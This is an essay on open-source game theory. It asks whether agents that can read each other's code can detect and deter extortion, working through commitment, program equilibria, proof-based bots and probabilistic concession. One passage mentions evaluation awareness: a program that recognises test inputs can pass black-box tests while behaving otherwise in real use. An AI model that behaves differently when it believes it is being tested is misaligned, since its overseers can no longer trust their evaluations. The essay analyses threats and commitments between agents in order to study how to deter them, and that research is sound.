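# Mutual Code-Reading as a Defence Against Extortion: Can Targets Detect and Punish Those Who Would Threaten Them?

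## What is the extortion problem between agents that can read each other's code?

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening an act that would harm the target and that the threatener would not otherwise want to carry out. The extortionist is the agent that makes such threats, or whose design leads it to make them, and the target is the agent it threatens. In a kidnapping for ransom, the kidnappers have to guess whether the family will pay, and the family has to guess whether the kidnappers will carry out their threat. But an extortionist that can inspect the target's decision procedure beforehand can see whether a threat would make the target concede, and threaten only if it would.

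Software is the obvious example of agents that can read each other's code, since one program can take another's source code as input. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, add human institutions, because one company can read another's bylaws. They call the study of such encounters open-source game theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count government constitutions and the weights of an AI model (the numbers that fix its behaviour) as programs. They caution that full access is a strong assumption, since outsiders can often query a model without seeing its weights. The problem is still easiest to state under full access, and the classical theory starts there.

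### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Treat these sums as utilities, that is, as direct measures of how good or bad an outcome is for each agent. A loss of 1,000 is then exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100, and an agent can lose more than it owns. (Baumann makes the same allowance when he lets Bob's money go negative.) Compared with a world in which Alice never threatens, the outcomes are:

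| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | −500 | −10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that a threatener loses nothing by making a threat. Baumann makes the same simplification but notes that real threats can take time to prepare and can damage the threatener's reputation. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests AI systems in scenarios with much the same elements: a threatener, a target, a threat, a demand and a loss to the threatener from carrying out the threat.

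The $500 cost makes this a clear case of extortion. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is telling the other side what he would want to do anyway. The second kind of threatener promises an act that he would have no incentive to perform, before or after the event, and hopes that the promise alone will change the other side's behaviour. Alice is of the second kind, because she would have no reason to pay $500 to press the button for its own sake. Baumann measures the harm against a "default option", roughly what the agent would have done if it were pursuing its own interests, and he admits that the notion is vague. In less clear cases, people disagree about where to set that baseline.

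### Why a threat needs a commitment

If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she won't press it if she takes each decision as it comes. Bob can work this out in advance, so he has no reason to pay. The threat fails because it isn't credible. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems describes credibility as the question of whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says.

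Schelling's remedy is commitment, which he described as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet helps only if the seller can see it, because a hidden commitment limits the buyer's options without influencing the seller.

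Alice can do something similar. She connects the button to a device that presses it automatically if the $1,000 has not arrived by noon, makes the device impossible to switch off, and shows it to Bob. She no longer has a decision to make if Bob refuses, so he has to choose between losing 1,000 and losing 10,000.

A software agent's commitment device can be a few lines of its own code. If Alice is a program with the rule "on refusal, press", and nothing in her can override the rule, then the rule commits her to pressing, and anyone who can read her source code can verify this.

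### Why a causal reasoner pays, and why that attracts threats

Suppose the encounter happens once and nobody else is watching, so Bob has no reputation to protect. Suppose too that Bob follows causal decision theory, the view that an agent should rank its options by what each would cause. Alice has already made the threat, and nothing Bob does now can change that. He loses 1,000 if he pays and 10,000 if he refuses, so he pays.

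In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks this is plainly correct. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, with no chance of ever being in a similar position again. He argues that this person should clearly pay. People who refuse may receive fewer threats, but that doesn't help someone who has already received one, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

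Schwarz also points out that blackmail is in the blackmailer's interest because paying is better for the victim than exposure. If the victim were known to prefer mutual ruin, the blackmailer would leave him alone, so the victim would be better off with a reputation for irrationality.

Suppose Alice cannot read Bob's code and thinks he will pay with probability *q*. If she binds herself to the threat, she expects 1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above one third. Now suppose she can read his code. If it compares the two losses and picks the smaller, she knows that *q* is 1, so she binds herself and collects. If it contains a policy of refusing to concede to threats, she knows that *q* is 0 and that a committed threat would cost her 500, so a sensible Alice does not threaten him. Bob therefore loses nothing if he has the refusal policy, even though refusing would be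 the worse choice once he was threatened, and he loses 1,000 if he would make the better choice at that point.

There is disagreement about what to conclude from this. Schwarz was reviewing functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under this theory, an agent should consider what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give, including the effects on anyone who predicts that answer, and Bob should therefore refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, though he concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should consider the threats its dispositions will attract. But he would give the agent enough pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than give in. The agent would then prefer to refuse, and causal decision theory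 would need no amendment.

When agents can read each other's code, it is natural to ask which program an engineer should write, because someone chooses the program before any threat exists and the other side responds to it.

### Program games and the copy-matching program

A program game is a model of that earlier choice. It begins with an ordinary game, which fixes the available actions and the payoffs. The players do not act in it directly. Each submits a program, each program receives the text of the other as input, and each then outputs an action. If player 1 submits *p*₁ and player 2 submits *p*₂, player 1's program plays *p*₁(*p*₂), player 2's plays *p*₂(*p*₁), and the payoffs are whatever the original game assigns to that pair of actions. (The programs must eventually stop and produce an action, or the rules must assign a default to one that runs forever.)

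A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one while the other's stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

The simplest illustration uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, yet each does best by keeping his own closed while the other's is open. With the payoffs that Caspar Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the game looks like this, with player 1's payoff first:

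| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose the players submit programs, and both choose one that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If either player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. Oesterheld traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988; Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later arrived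 at it again. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and program games in general have many equilibria.

The trick relies on the fact, which Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Reading programs as files also removes a difficulty with conditional promises. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, describe two people planning holidays, one of whom will go only if the other goes, while the other will go only if the first stays at home. These promises are circular, so they don't determine who goes. The copy-matching program avoids this problem because it can compare two texts without working out what the other program will do.

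This device is fragile, however. Andrew Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs will defect against each other if one contains an irrelevant comment that the other lacks, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Critch and others have since designed programs that look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, which removes the need for an exact match.

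The copy-matching program is relevant to extortion because it shows that an agent can enforce terms in a single encounter, with no court or future dealings, by reading the other agent's code. Defecting is the better move in the Prisoner's Dilemma anyway, so the program loses nothing by defecting against programs that aren't copies of it. But if Alice has truly bound herself to her threat, refusing costs Bob 9,000 more than paying. A policy of refusing therefore benefits him only if it stops her from making the threat.

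### The target can read the attacker too

So far, only Alice has read the other agent's code. If Bob can read hers too, he can check whether it contains a routine for finding agents that pay and threatening them. Bob's program could refuse every demand from an agent with such a routine, or it could retaliate, accepting some loss to harm the extortionist. Alice would read this in Bob's code and expect a committed threat to bring her −500 or worse instead of the +1,000 she had hoped for. Her designer would then have no reason to build an extortionist. On this view, the extortionist has an advantage only when it can read its target's code and the target can't read its code.

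Bob would have to make his policy visible early. Schelling observed that the time to show stubbornness is before the other side commits itself, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives with the threat does no good.

Reading code makes a threat more believable as well as easier to detect. When Bob cannot see Alice's code, she may be bluffing, and he should refuse if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is below one in ten (a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 is as bad as a sure loss of $1,000). Reading the code removes this uncertainty. If the code leaves the decision until after he refuses, and Alice minds losing the $500, the threat is empty and he can safely ignore it. But if the code presses the button automatically, reading it hurts Bob, because he then knows that refusing will lose him the $10,000 and no longer has the doubt that might have justified holding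 out.

Work on AI agents has run into the same problem. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that agents able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports a finding by Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues about agents that can simulate one another at a cost. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible.

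Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can see each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. He finds two outcomes equally plausible. The target might refuse to give in, and the extortionist, foreseeing this, would never make the threat. Or the extortionist might verifiably commit to carrying out the threat, and the target, foreseeing this, would give in. He thinks it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides favours the extortionist or the target.

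## How could a target detect a would-be extortionist, and what could it do then?

To reach the first of Baumann's two outcomes, in which the extortionist never makes the threat, Bob's program must be able to tell from Alice's code whether she is an extortionist, and respond in a way that means she can expect to lose by threatening him.

### Testing the opponent on a third program

Bob's program needs to check how Alice's program would treat other agents, because checking only whether Alice will threaten Bob reveals little. Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's, threatens him if he would pay, and otherwise leaves him alone. If Bob refuses threats, it leaves him alone, as would a program that never extorts anyone. The two programs differ only in how they treat agents that pay.

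*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a third-party test of this kind. Its program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so a player can defect against it without being punished.

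They also proved that PrudentBot needs to consider how its opponent treats a third party. Their simpler program FairBot cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If a program acts only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, and it cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both cooperate with it and it has no other evidence to tell them apart.

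PrudentBot uses the test to find opponents it can safely exploit. Bob can use the same test to find opponents that exploit others, with a different dummy. Let PayBot be a program that concedes to every threat. A detector then needs only a few lines:

```
PayBot(opponent):
    return PAY

Guard(opponent):
    if opponent(PayBot) == THREATEN:
        return REFUSE
    else:
        return BARGAIN
```

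The output is the program's policy towards this particular opponent. REFUSE means conceding to no threat from it, and BARGAIN means treating its demands as ordinary offers. The would-be extortionist from the start of this section looks like this:

```
Extortionist(target):
    if target(Extortionist) == PAY:
        return THREATEN
    else:
        return LEAVE_ALONE
```

When Extortionist meets Guard, it runs Guard to see what Guard would do. Guard runs a second copy of Extortionist against PayBot. That copy runs PayBot, gets PAY, and returns THREATEN. Guard therefore returns REFUSE, and the original Extortionist returns LEAVE_ALONE. The chain stops after four calls because PayBot doesn't run anything.

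Bob could add a second dummy, RefuseBot, which never concedes. A program that threatens PayBot but not RefuseBot responds to its target's policy, so Bob can deter it by visibly committing to refuse. If it threatens both, it ignores the target's code, and refusal alone won't stop it.

Alice's designer can defeat this test by adding a line that leaves the target alone if its text is PayBot's, and threatening every other agent that pays. Duclaux and colleagues point out more generally that black-box testing deters bad behaviour only if the program cannot tell test inputs from real ones. They connect this with evaluation awareness in AI systems, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Bob could disguise the dummy by copying his own program and changing only its final answer to PAY. But to be convincing, the copy must also inspect its opponent, as Bob does, and then the chain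 of calls may no longer end.

### Matching text, running the program, proving things about it

Guard's first line asks what the opponent would do to PayBot, and Bob's program has three ways of answering.

A target can compare the text of its opponent's program with a list of known programs. A list of known extortionists is quick to check, but an extortionist can evade it by changing one comment. A list of approved programs instead rejects harmless programs that aren't on it. Barasz and colleagues object that such lists require someone to do all the reasoning about whom to trust in advance, outside the program.

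A target can run the opponent against PayBot and see how it behaves, as Guard does. The result doesn't depend on the style or language of the opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) recommends simulation for opponents that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But each run shows only what the opponent did that time. An extortionist that threatens agents like PayBot one time in ten has a 90% chance of getting through one run undetected and a 12% chance of getting through twenty.

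Bob's program can also search for a proof about the opponent's behaviour. A proof can cover every possible random draw at once, but the code must be suited to proof, and the search can take very long. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any procedure that decides a non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs. Cooper and colleagues faced this limit when they wanted to know whether an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers, so their program checks whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. Bob could use a similar test and suspect any program that contains a routine for binding itself to harm others. He would catch every extortionist whose routine he can recognise, along with some harmless programs that contain such a routine but never use it.

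### Random cut-offs

Suppose each program is written to check what the other would do to it in particular. Bob's program runs Alice's on Bob's code, which makes Alice's program run Bob's on her code, and so on without end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. Its program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, each nested simulation has a chance ε of being the last. Eventually one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain has 19 nested simulations on average.

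A defector benefits from the outright cooperation without cooperating in return. With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, a player who switches to DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. Mutual cooperation gives 3, so switching brings no gain as long as ε is at most 2/3. A smaller ε reduces what the defector gets but lengthens the chain of simulations, and the blog post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the method's problems. A target could use this method against extortion by making refusal its cut-off answer, so that an extortionist whose simulation reaches the cut-off learns that the target won't pay.

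These random programs can also fail strict tests. PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and Oesterheld's program fails because it occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. In his later note on compatibility, Oesterheld fixes this by requiring only proof that the opponent defects with at least some set probability, no higher than 1 − ε. With this change, his program cooperates with PrudentBot and the other main proof-based designs. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. Defenders therefore don't need to agree on a method, as long as they avoid text matching, and an extortion detector would do well to use a threshold too.

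Running more than one opponent is harder. If a program runs two others, each with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below a half, that is more than one, so the runs can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. To keep everyone cooperating, player 1 has to punish whoever defected first. If it runs only one opponent, chosen at random, and sees player 2 defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3. A bystander that wanted to punish extortionists would have the same problem, since Bob's retaliation looks like aggression to anyone who hasn't seen what Alice did first.

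Their solution relies on a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can see. Each program uses the sequence to work out how many levels of simulation remain, and passes a shortened sequence to every program it runs. All the branches of simulation then end together, so each program can feasibly run all the others.

### Löb's theorem

Proof search also seems circular. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. When the opponent is another FairBot, such a proof seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof. The two programs do cooperate, but when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

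The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. To apply the theorem, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By its code, the first FairBot cooperates if B has a proof, and the second cooperates if A has a proof.
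2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each half, so both programs would cooperate. Hence if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, since they rely only on the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Both searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem extends this to programs that stop after checking all proofs of up to *k* characters, if *k* is large enough.

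A program's default, meaning what it does when its search finds nothing, is very important. Critch and colleagues compare a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The suspicious program is FairBot with a limited search, so two of them cooperate. Two trusting programs defect, because by the same theorem the prediction that they will defect is self-fulfilling. Duclaux and colleagues settled the mixed case, previously an open problem, by showing that the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, however long the searches, so the trusting program does badly against both kinds of opponent.

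If Bob relies on proofs, then, he has a reason to put the burden of proof on the opponent:

```
CautiousGuard(opponent):
    if proof_found("opponent(PayBot) == LEAVE_ALONE", k):
        return BARGAIN
    else:
        return REFUSE
```

A program with no threatening routine passes easily, since a short proof shows that it never threatens anyone. An opponent that is itself a defender can be harder to clear. Suppose Carol's program harms anyone it can prove to be an extortionist. PayBot threatens nobody, so Carol's program finds no such proof and leaves PayBot alone. To prove this, Bob's program has to prove that Carol's search fails. This is difficult because an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a search for a proof must fail also proves that the system is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system like Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

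PrudentBot meets the same obstacle when it checks how a proof-searching opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues run that check in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. That solution isn't available when searches have limited length. Duclaux and colleagues show that a limited PrudentBot exists, but nobody knows whether a proof that a search of length *k* fails can fit within length *k*. Two limited PrudentBots cooperate with each other if it can and defect if it can't. Two retaliators that inspect each other could likewise each fail to clear the other. Giving the check a much longer limit than the search it is checking might avoid this.

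### What refusal, retaliation and occasional concession cost

Once Bob has decided that Alice is an extortionist, his simplest response is to always refuse, which deters her if she responds to his code. He loses 10,000 under this policy only when someone threatens him anyway, perhaps because they misread his code or ignored it.

Bob can reduce that loss without making himself a worthwhile target. Suppose his code pays with probability *p* and refuses otherwise. Alice's expected gain from a threat is still 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), but Bob now chooses *p*, and she reads it in his code instead of guessing. He therefore sets *p* at or slightly below 1/3, her break-even point. If she threatens him anyway, he expects to lose 7,000.

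Retaliation raises the cap on *p*, the probability that Bob gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she carries out her threat, the result is the same as if he had no button and hers cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. Alice's expected gain from threatening him is then 1,000*p* − 2,500(1 − *p*), so the cap rises to 5/7. At that cap, Bob's expected loss when threatened is 5/7 of $1,000 plus 2/7 of $11,000, or about $3,857.

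| Bob's policy | Chance that he pays | Alice's expected gain from threatening | Bob's expected loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | −500 | 10,000 |
| Concede up to the cap | 1/3 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Always refuse, then retaliate | 0 | −2,500 | 11,000 |
| Concede up to the higher cap, otherwise retaliate | 5/7 | 0 | 3,857 |

If Bob always refuses, the button makes him worse off, because he loses another 1,000 each time he presses it. It helps him only by letting him concede more often. At the cap, the button is worth having as long as pressing it costs Bob less than six times what it costs Alice. But his threat to press it isn't credible by itself, because once Alice has carried out her threat, pressing the button costs him 1,000 and gains him nothing. He therefore needs a commitment in his code, just as she did. Baumann suspects that people find it psychologically easier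 to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

The cap also depends on the size of the demand. If carrying out the threat costs Alice *c* and she demands *d*, Bob can pay with probability up to *c*/(*c* + *d*). Without the counter-button, he could pay a $100 demand five times in six, but a $10,000 demand less than one time in twenty. A well-designed target would therefore publish a payment probability for each size of demand, so that Alice cannot gain by changing what she asks for.

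This can fail if Bob misjudges Alice's costs or if she learns his random draw before she commits herself. If he pays one time in three because he assumes that pressing her button costs her $500, but it really costs $100, she gains an average of about $267 per threat. When he can't read her costs, always refusing is safer. If she can read the random seed along with his code, she will threaten him only when he is going to pay, and collect $1,000 each time.

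### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

The idea of conceding just rarely enough comes from bargaining. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who considers each offer in isolation accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* reports a different policy, which Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested informally. The responder first settles on a fair share, here $5, and accepts any offer at or above it. A lower offer of *q* dollars gets accepted with probability

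(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $6. The responder accepts it about 83% of the time, just under 5/6, so the proposer expects about $4.98, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. The responder accepts an offer of $3 about 71% of the time, so the proposer expects about $4.97. The exponent 1.01 makes the proposer's expected gain fall a little further with each step away from the fair split. Without it, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from any unfair offer and would have no reason to prefer the fair one.

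Rejecting every offer below $5 would also discourage low offers, but two agents who disagreed slightly about the fair share, one thinking it was $5 and the other $4.99, would then get nothing. Under the probabilistic rule they nearly always reach a deal. The responder who gets the $4 offer expects $3.32 instead of nothing. Rejected offers still waste money, and the rule assumes a fair share without deriving it.

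Arbital extends the principle to extortion, arguing that a prudent agent either ignores destructive threats or lets them be carried out often enough to remove the extortionist's expected gain. Bob can give in to Alice's threat less often than a responder can accept the $4 offer, because the two cases have different baselines. A proposer who makes a fair offer gets $5, so one who asks for $6 can succeed just under five times in six and still come out behind. Alice gains nothing by leaving Bob alone, so he has to hold her expected gain from the threat to zero.

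### Punishing the threat or the disposition

So far, Bob has used the counter-button only after Alice carries out her threat. Baumann mentions a stricter policy, in which the target punishes any threat, even one that is never carried out. Suppose Bob pays every time and then presses his button. Alice collects 1,000 and loses 2,000, so the threat isn't worth making even though he always pays. If she makes it anyway, he loses only 2,000. In theory, this beats every policy in the table. But Alice can reply by wiring her device to go off if Bob pays and then retaliates, which leaves him worse off than if he had just paid. Punishing an executed threat is harder to counter, because by then Alice has nothing left to threaten him with.

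Bob could also punish Alice for failing the PayBot test, although she has threatened nobody. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program that reads another's code can reward or punish any feature of it, even an arbitrary one. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore punishes FairBot and PrudentBot for protecting themselves against DefectBot. Because such programs are possible, no program does best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but if Bob's test mistakes a hard bargainer for an extortionist, he will punish the wrong agent.

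Pressing the counter-button would cost Bob 1,000 and give him no extra protection, because his policy of refusing already makes Extortionist leave him alone. The benefit goes to agents that pay. Suppose Extortionist meets many agents, some of which pay and some of which refuse. If the refusers only refuse, Extortionist earns 1,000 from each payer and loses nothing on the rest, so it is worth building if any agents pay. If the refusers also press counter-buttons against every program that fails the PayBot test, Extortionist loses 2,000 to each of them, so it is worth building only if more than two thirds of the agents pay.

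But each refuser loses something by pressing its own button, so it would prefer the others to do the punishing. Baumann describes protection against extortion as a public good with this free-rider problem. Agents that also trade with one another can punish at less loss to themselves by refusing to cooperate with programs that fail the test. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the punisher loses nothing by doing this.

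## Does mutual readability make refusal the only stable outcome?

It does not. Even when both programs can read each other in full, a pair in which Alice threatens and Bob pays can be as stable as one in which Bob refuses and Alice leaves him alone.

### Two equilibria

Give each player a choice of two programs. Alice can submit one that never threatens anybody, or one that threatens everybody and presses the button whenever the money doesn't arrive. Bob can submit RefuseBot or PayBot. Alice's payoff comes first:

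| | Bob submits RefuseBot | Bob submits PayBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice never threatens** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice threatens everybody** | −500, −10,000 | +1,000, −1,000 |

Suppose Alice submits a program that never threatens and Bob submits RefuseBot. If she switches to a program that threatens him, he refuses, and she gets 0 if she backs down or −500 if she presses the button. Bob can't gain by switching either, because he gets 0 whatever he submits. So this pair is a program equilibrium, which I'll call the no-threat equilibrium.

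Now suppose Alice threatens everybody and Bob submits PayBot. Alice gets 1,000, the most she can get in this game, and Bob loses 1,000. If Bob switches to another program, Alice will still threaten him, and he will lose the same 1,000 if that program pays or 10,000 if it refuses. Neither player gains by switching, so this extortion equilibrium is also a program equilibrium.

Bob can't escape the extortion equilibrium by detecting threats better. If he switches from PayBot to Guard, Guard correctly finds that Alice's program threatens PayBot and refuses to pay, so Bob loses 10,000. Guard protects him only against programs that respond to his code. If Alice had submitted Extortionist, which threatens only agents that pay, Bob could save his 1,000 by switching from PayBot to RefuseBot. The extortion equilibrium therefore requires Alice to submit a program that threatens regardless of what it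 reads, and whether she would dare to do so is a separate question.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, then two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium, no matter how much the programs can learn about each other. The two equilibria also match the two outcomes that Baumann found equally plausible for agents that simulate each other perfectly.

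### The folk theorem

Readable code also makes many other outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible pairs that give each player at least her threat point. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it through some choice of actions, including independent random choices. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold her when she responds as well as she can. Economists call this result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games.

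The proof extends the copy-matching program. For any feasible payoffs that meet the condition, both players submit the same text, which contains each player's part in producing those payoffs and a punishment for each player. Each program plays its part if the two texts match, and otherwise plays whatever holds the other player to her threat point. A player who submits anything else therefore gets at most her threat point, which is no better than what she would get by submitting the shared text. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than her threat point, because in a two-player game she can always secure that much with a program that ignores its opponent and plays her safest strategy, randomising if necessary.

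In the table above, Alice's threat point is 0, because Bob can refuse. Bob's is −1,000, because Alice can threaten him and his best response is then to pay. So every feasible outcome is stable if Alice at least breaks even and Bob loses no more than 1,000 on average. In one such outcome, Alice threatens half the time and Bob always pays.

Some of the stable outcomes are wasteful. Suppose the shared text has Alice threaten one time in seven and Bob pay one time in three. Alice breaks even. Bob expects to lose 7,000 when she threatens him, so he loses 1,000 on average, and Alice destroys all his money in two encounters out of every 21. If she never threatened, Bob would be better off and she would be no worse off. But the outcome is stable because neither can gain by changing programs alone. If Alice changes hers, Bob's program refuses all her demands, so she can't get more than 0. If Bob changes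 his, Alice's program threatens him every time, so he loses at least 1,000.

These punishments are themselves threats. Alice's program threatens Bob with certain extortion if he edits his code, and Bob's would give up 9,000 to deny Alice 1,000. The theorem requires only that a punishment deter the player who switches, not that the punisher want to carry it out or that the outcome it protects be fair. The device that lets two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore also sustain extortion. If Alice could choose the size of her demand, she could push Bob's threat point down to nearly −10,000, and it would also be stable for him to hand over almost everything.

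*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger version for two players, in which the players can also randomise together. In one of its examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Two players who randomise independently can get at most 3⅛ each on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give them an average of 5 each.

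Their construction lets the players toss that coin without a referee. Each submits a plan and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the devices that act for the players add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to choose the outcome. Neither player can bias the result if the other picks a number at random. If the plans differ, both devices punish.

Commitment is also voluntary in this model. A player can decline to commit and play the original game without revealing her intended move to the other player's device. Declining wouldn't help Bob in the extortion equilibrium, since Alice's program would threaten him anyway.

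Kalai and colleagues note that having so many equilibria gives the players a serious coordination problem. They expect that a buyer and a seller who can talk beforehand will probably settle on the same contract, because both want a deal. Alice and Bob want different equilibria, so talking may not lead them to the same one.

### Reasons to expect the no-threat outcome

Neither equilibrium is more efficient than the other. Bob's payment only transfers 1,000 from him to Alice, so their payoffs add up to zero in both equilibria.

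Each time Alice presses the button, she and Bob lose 10,500 between them. If every target paid, an agent equally likely to end up in either role would break even on extortion. If one threat in a hundred were carried out, the agent would lose about 50 per encounter on average and would prefer a world without threats.

Baumann connects this with updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. Such an agent might never extort anyone, even when it could profit, if it believed its choices were closely linked to those of similar agents. An agent without such a theory loses its reason to oppose extortion once it is confident that it will only make threats and never face them.

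Another argument is that Bob will use his refusal policy more than once. Refusing Alice costs him 9,000 more than paying, but he recovers this if other would-be extortionists are watching and it spares him nine later demands of the same size. Alice can also use her threats more than once. Pressing the button costs her 500, which she recovers as soon as it frightens one later target into paying. On these payoffs, a reputation for ruthlessness makes up for its cost much sooner than a reputation for refusing. Readable code would let Alice as well as Bob avoid these losses, since each could show others their policy directly.

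Baumann points out that a reputation for extortion also hurts the extortionist, who loses future trade with the target and perhaps with others who would have cooperated. He expects that such a reputation usually works against the threatener, but he is far from certain, and he gives the mafia and school bullies as possible exceptions.

He also doubts that many extortionists could profitably threaten the same target at once. Suppose eleven Alices each demand $1,000 from Bob. Paying them all would cost him $11,000, more than losing everything would, so even a causal reasoner would refuse.

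### Coalitions and third-party punishment

Targets might also protect one another. Suppose Bob and nine others each have a counter-button that, when pressed, costs Alice $2,000 and its owner $1,000. All ten commit to pressing theirs if Alice carries out a threat against any of them. Carrying out a threat would then cost her $20,500. By the formula for occasional concession, Bob could pay a $1,000 demand about 95% of the time and still leave her with no expected profit. If the coalition's code deters Alice, nobody has to press a button.

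If she threatens Bob anyway and he refuses, the other nine must each pay 1,000 to punish her for harming someone else, so they face the same free-rider problem as the refusers who punish Extortionist. Baumann expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute most to this sort of protection.

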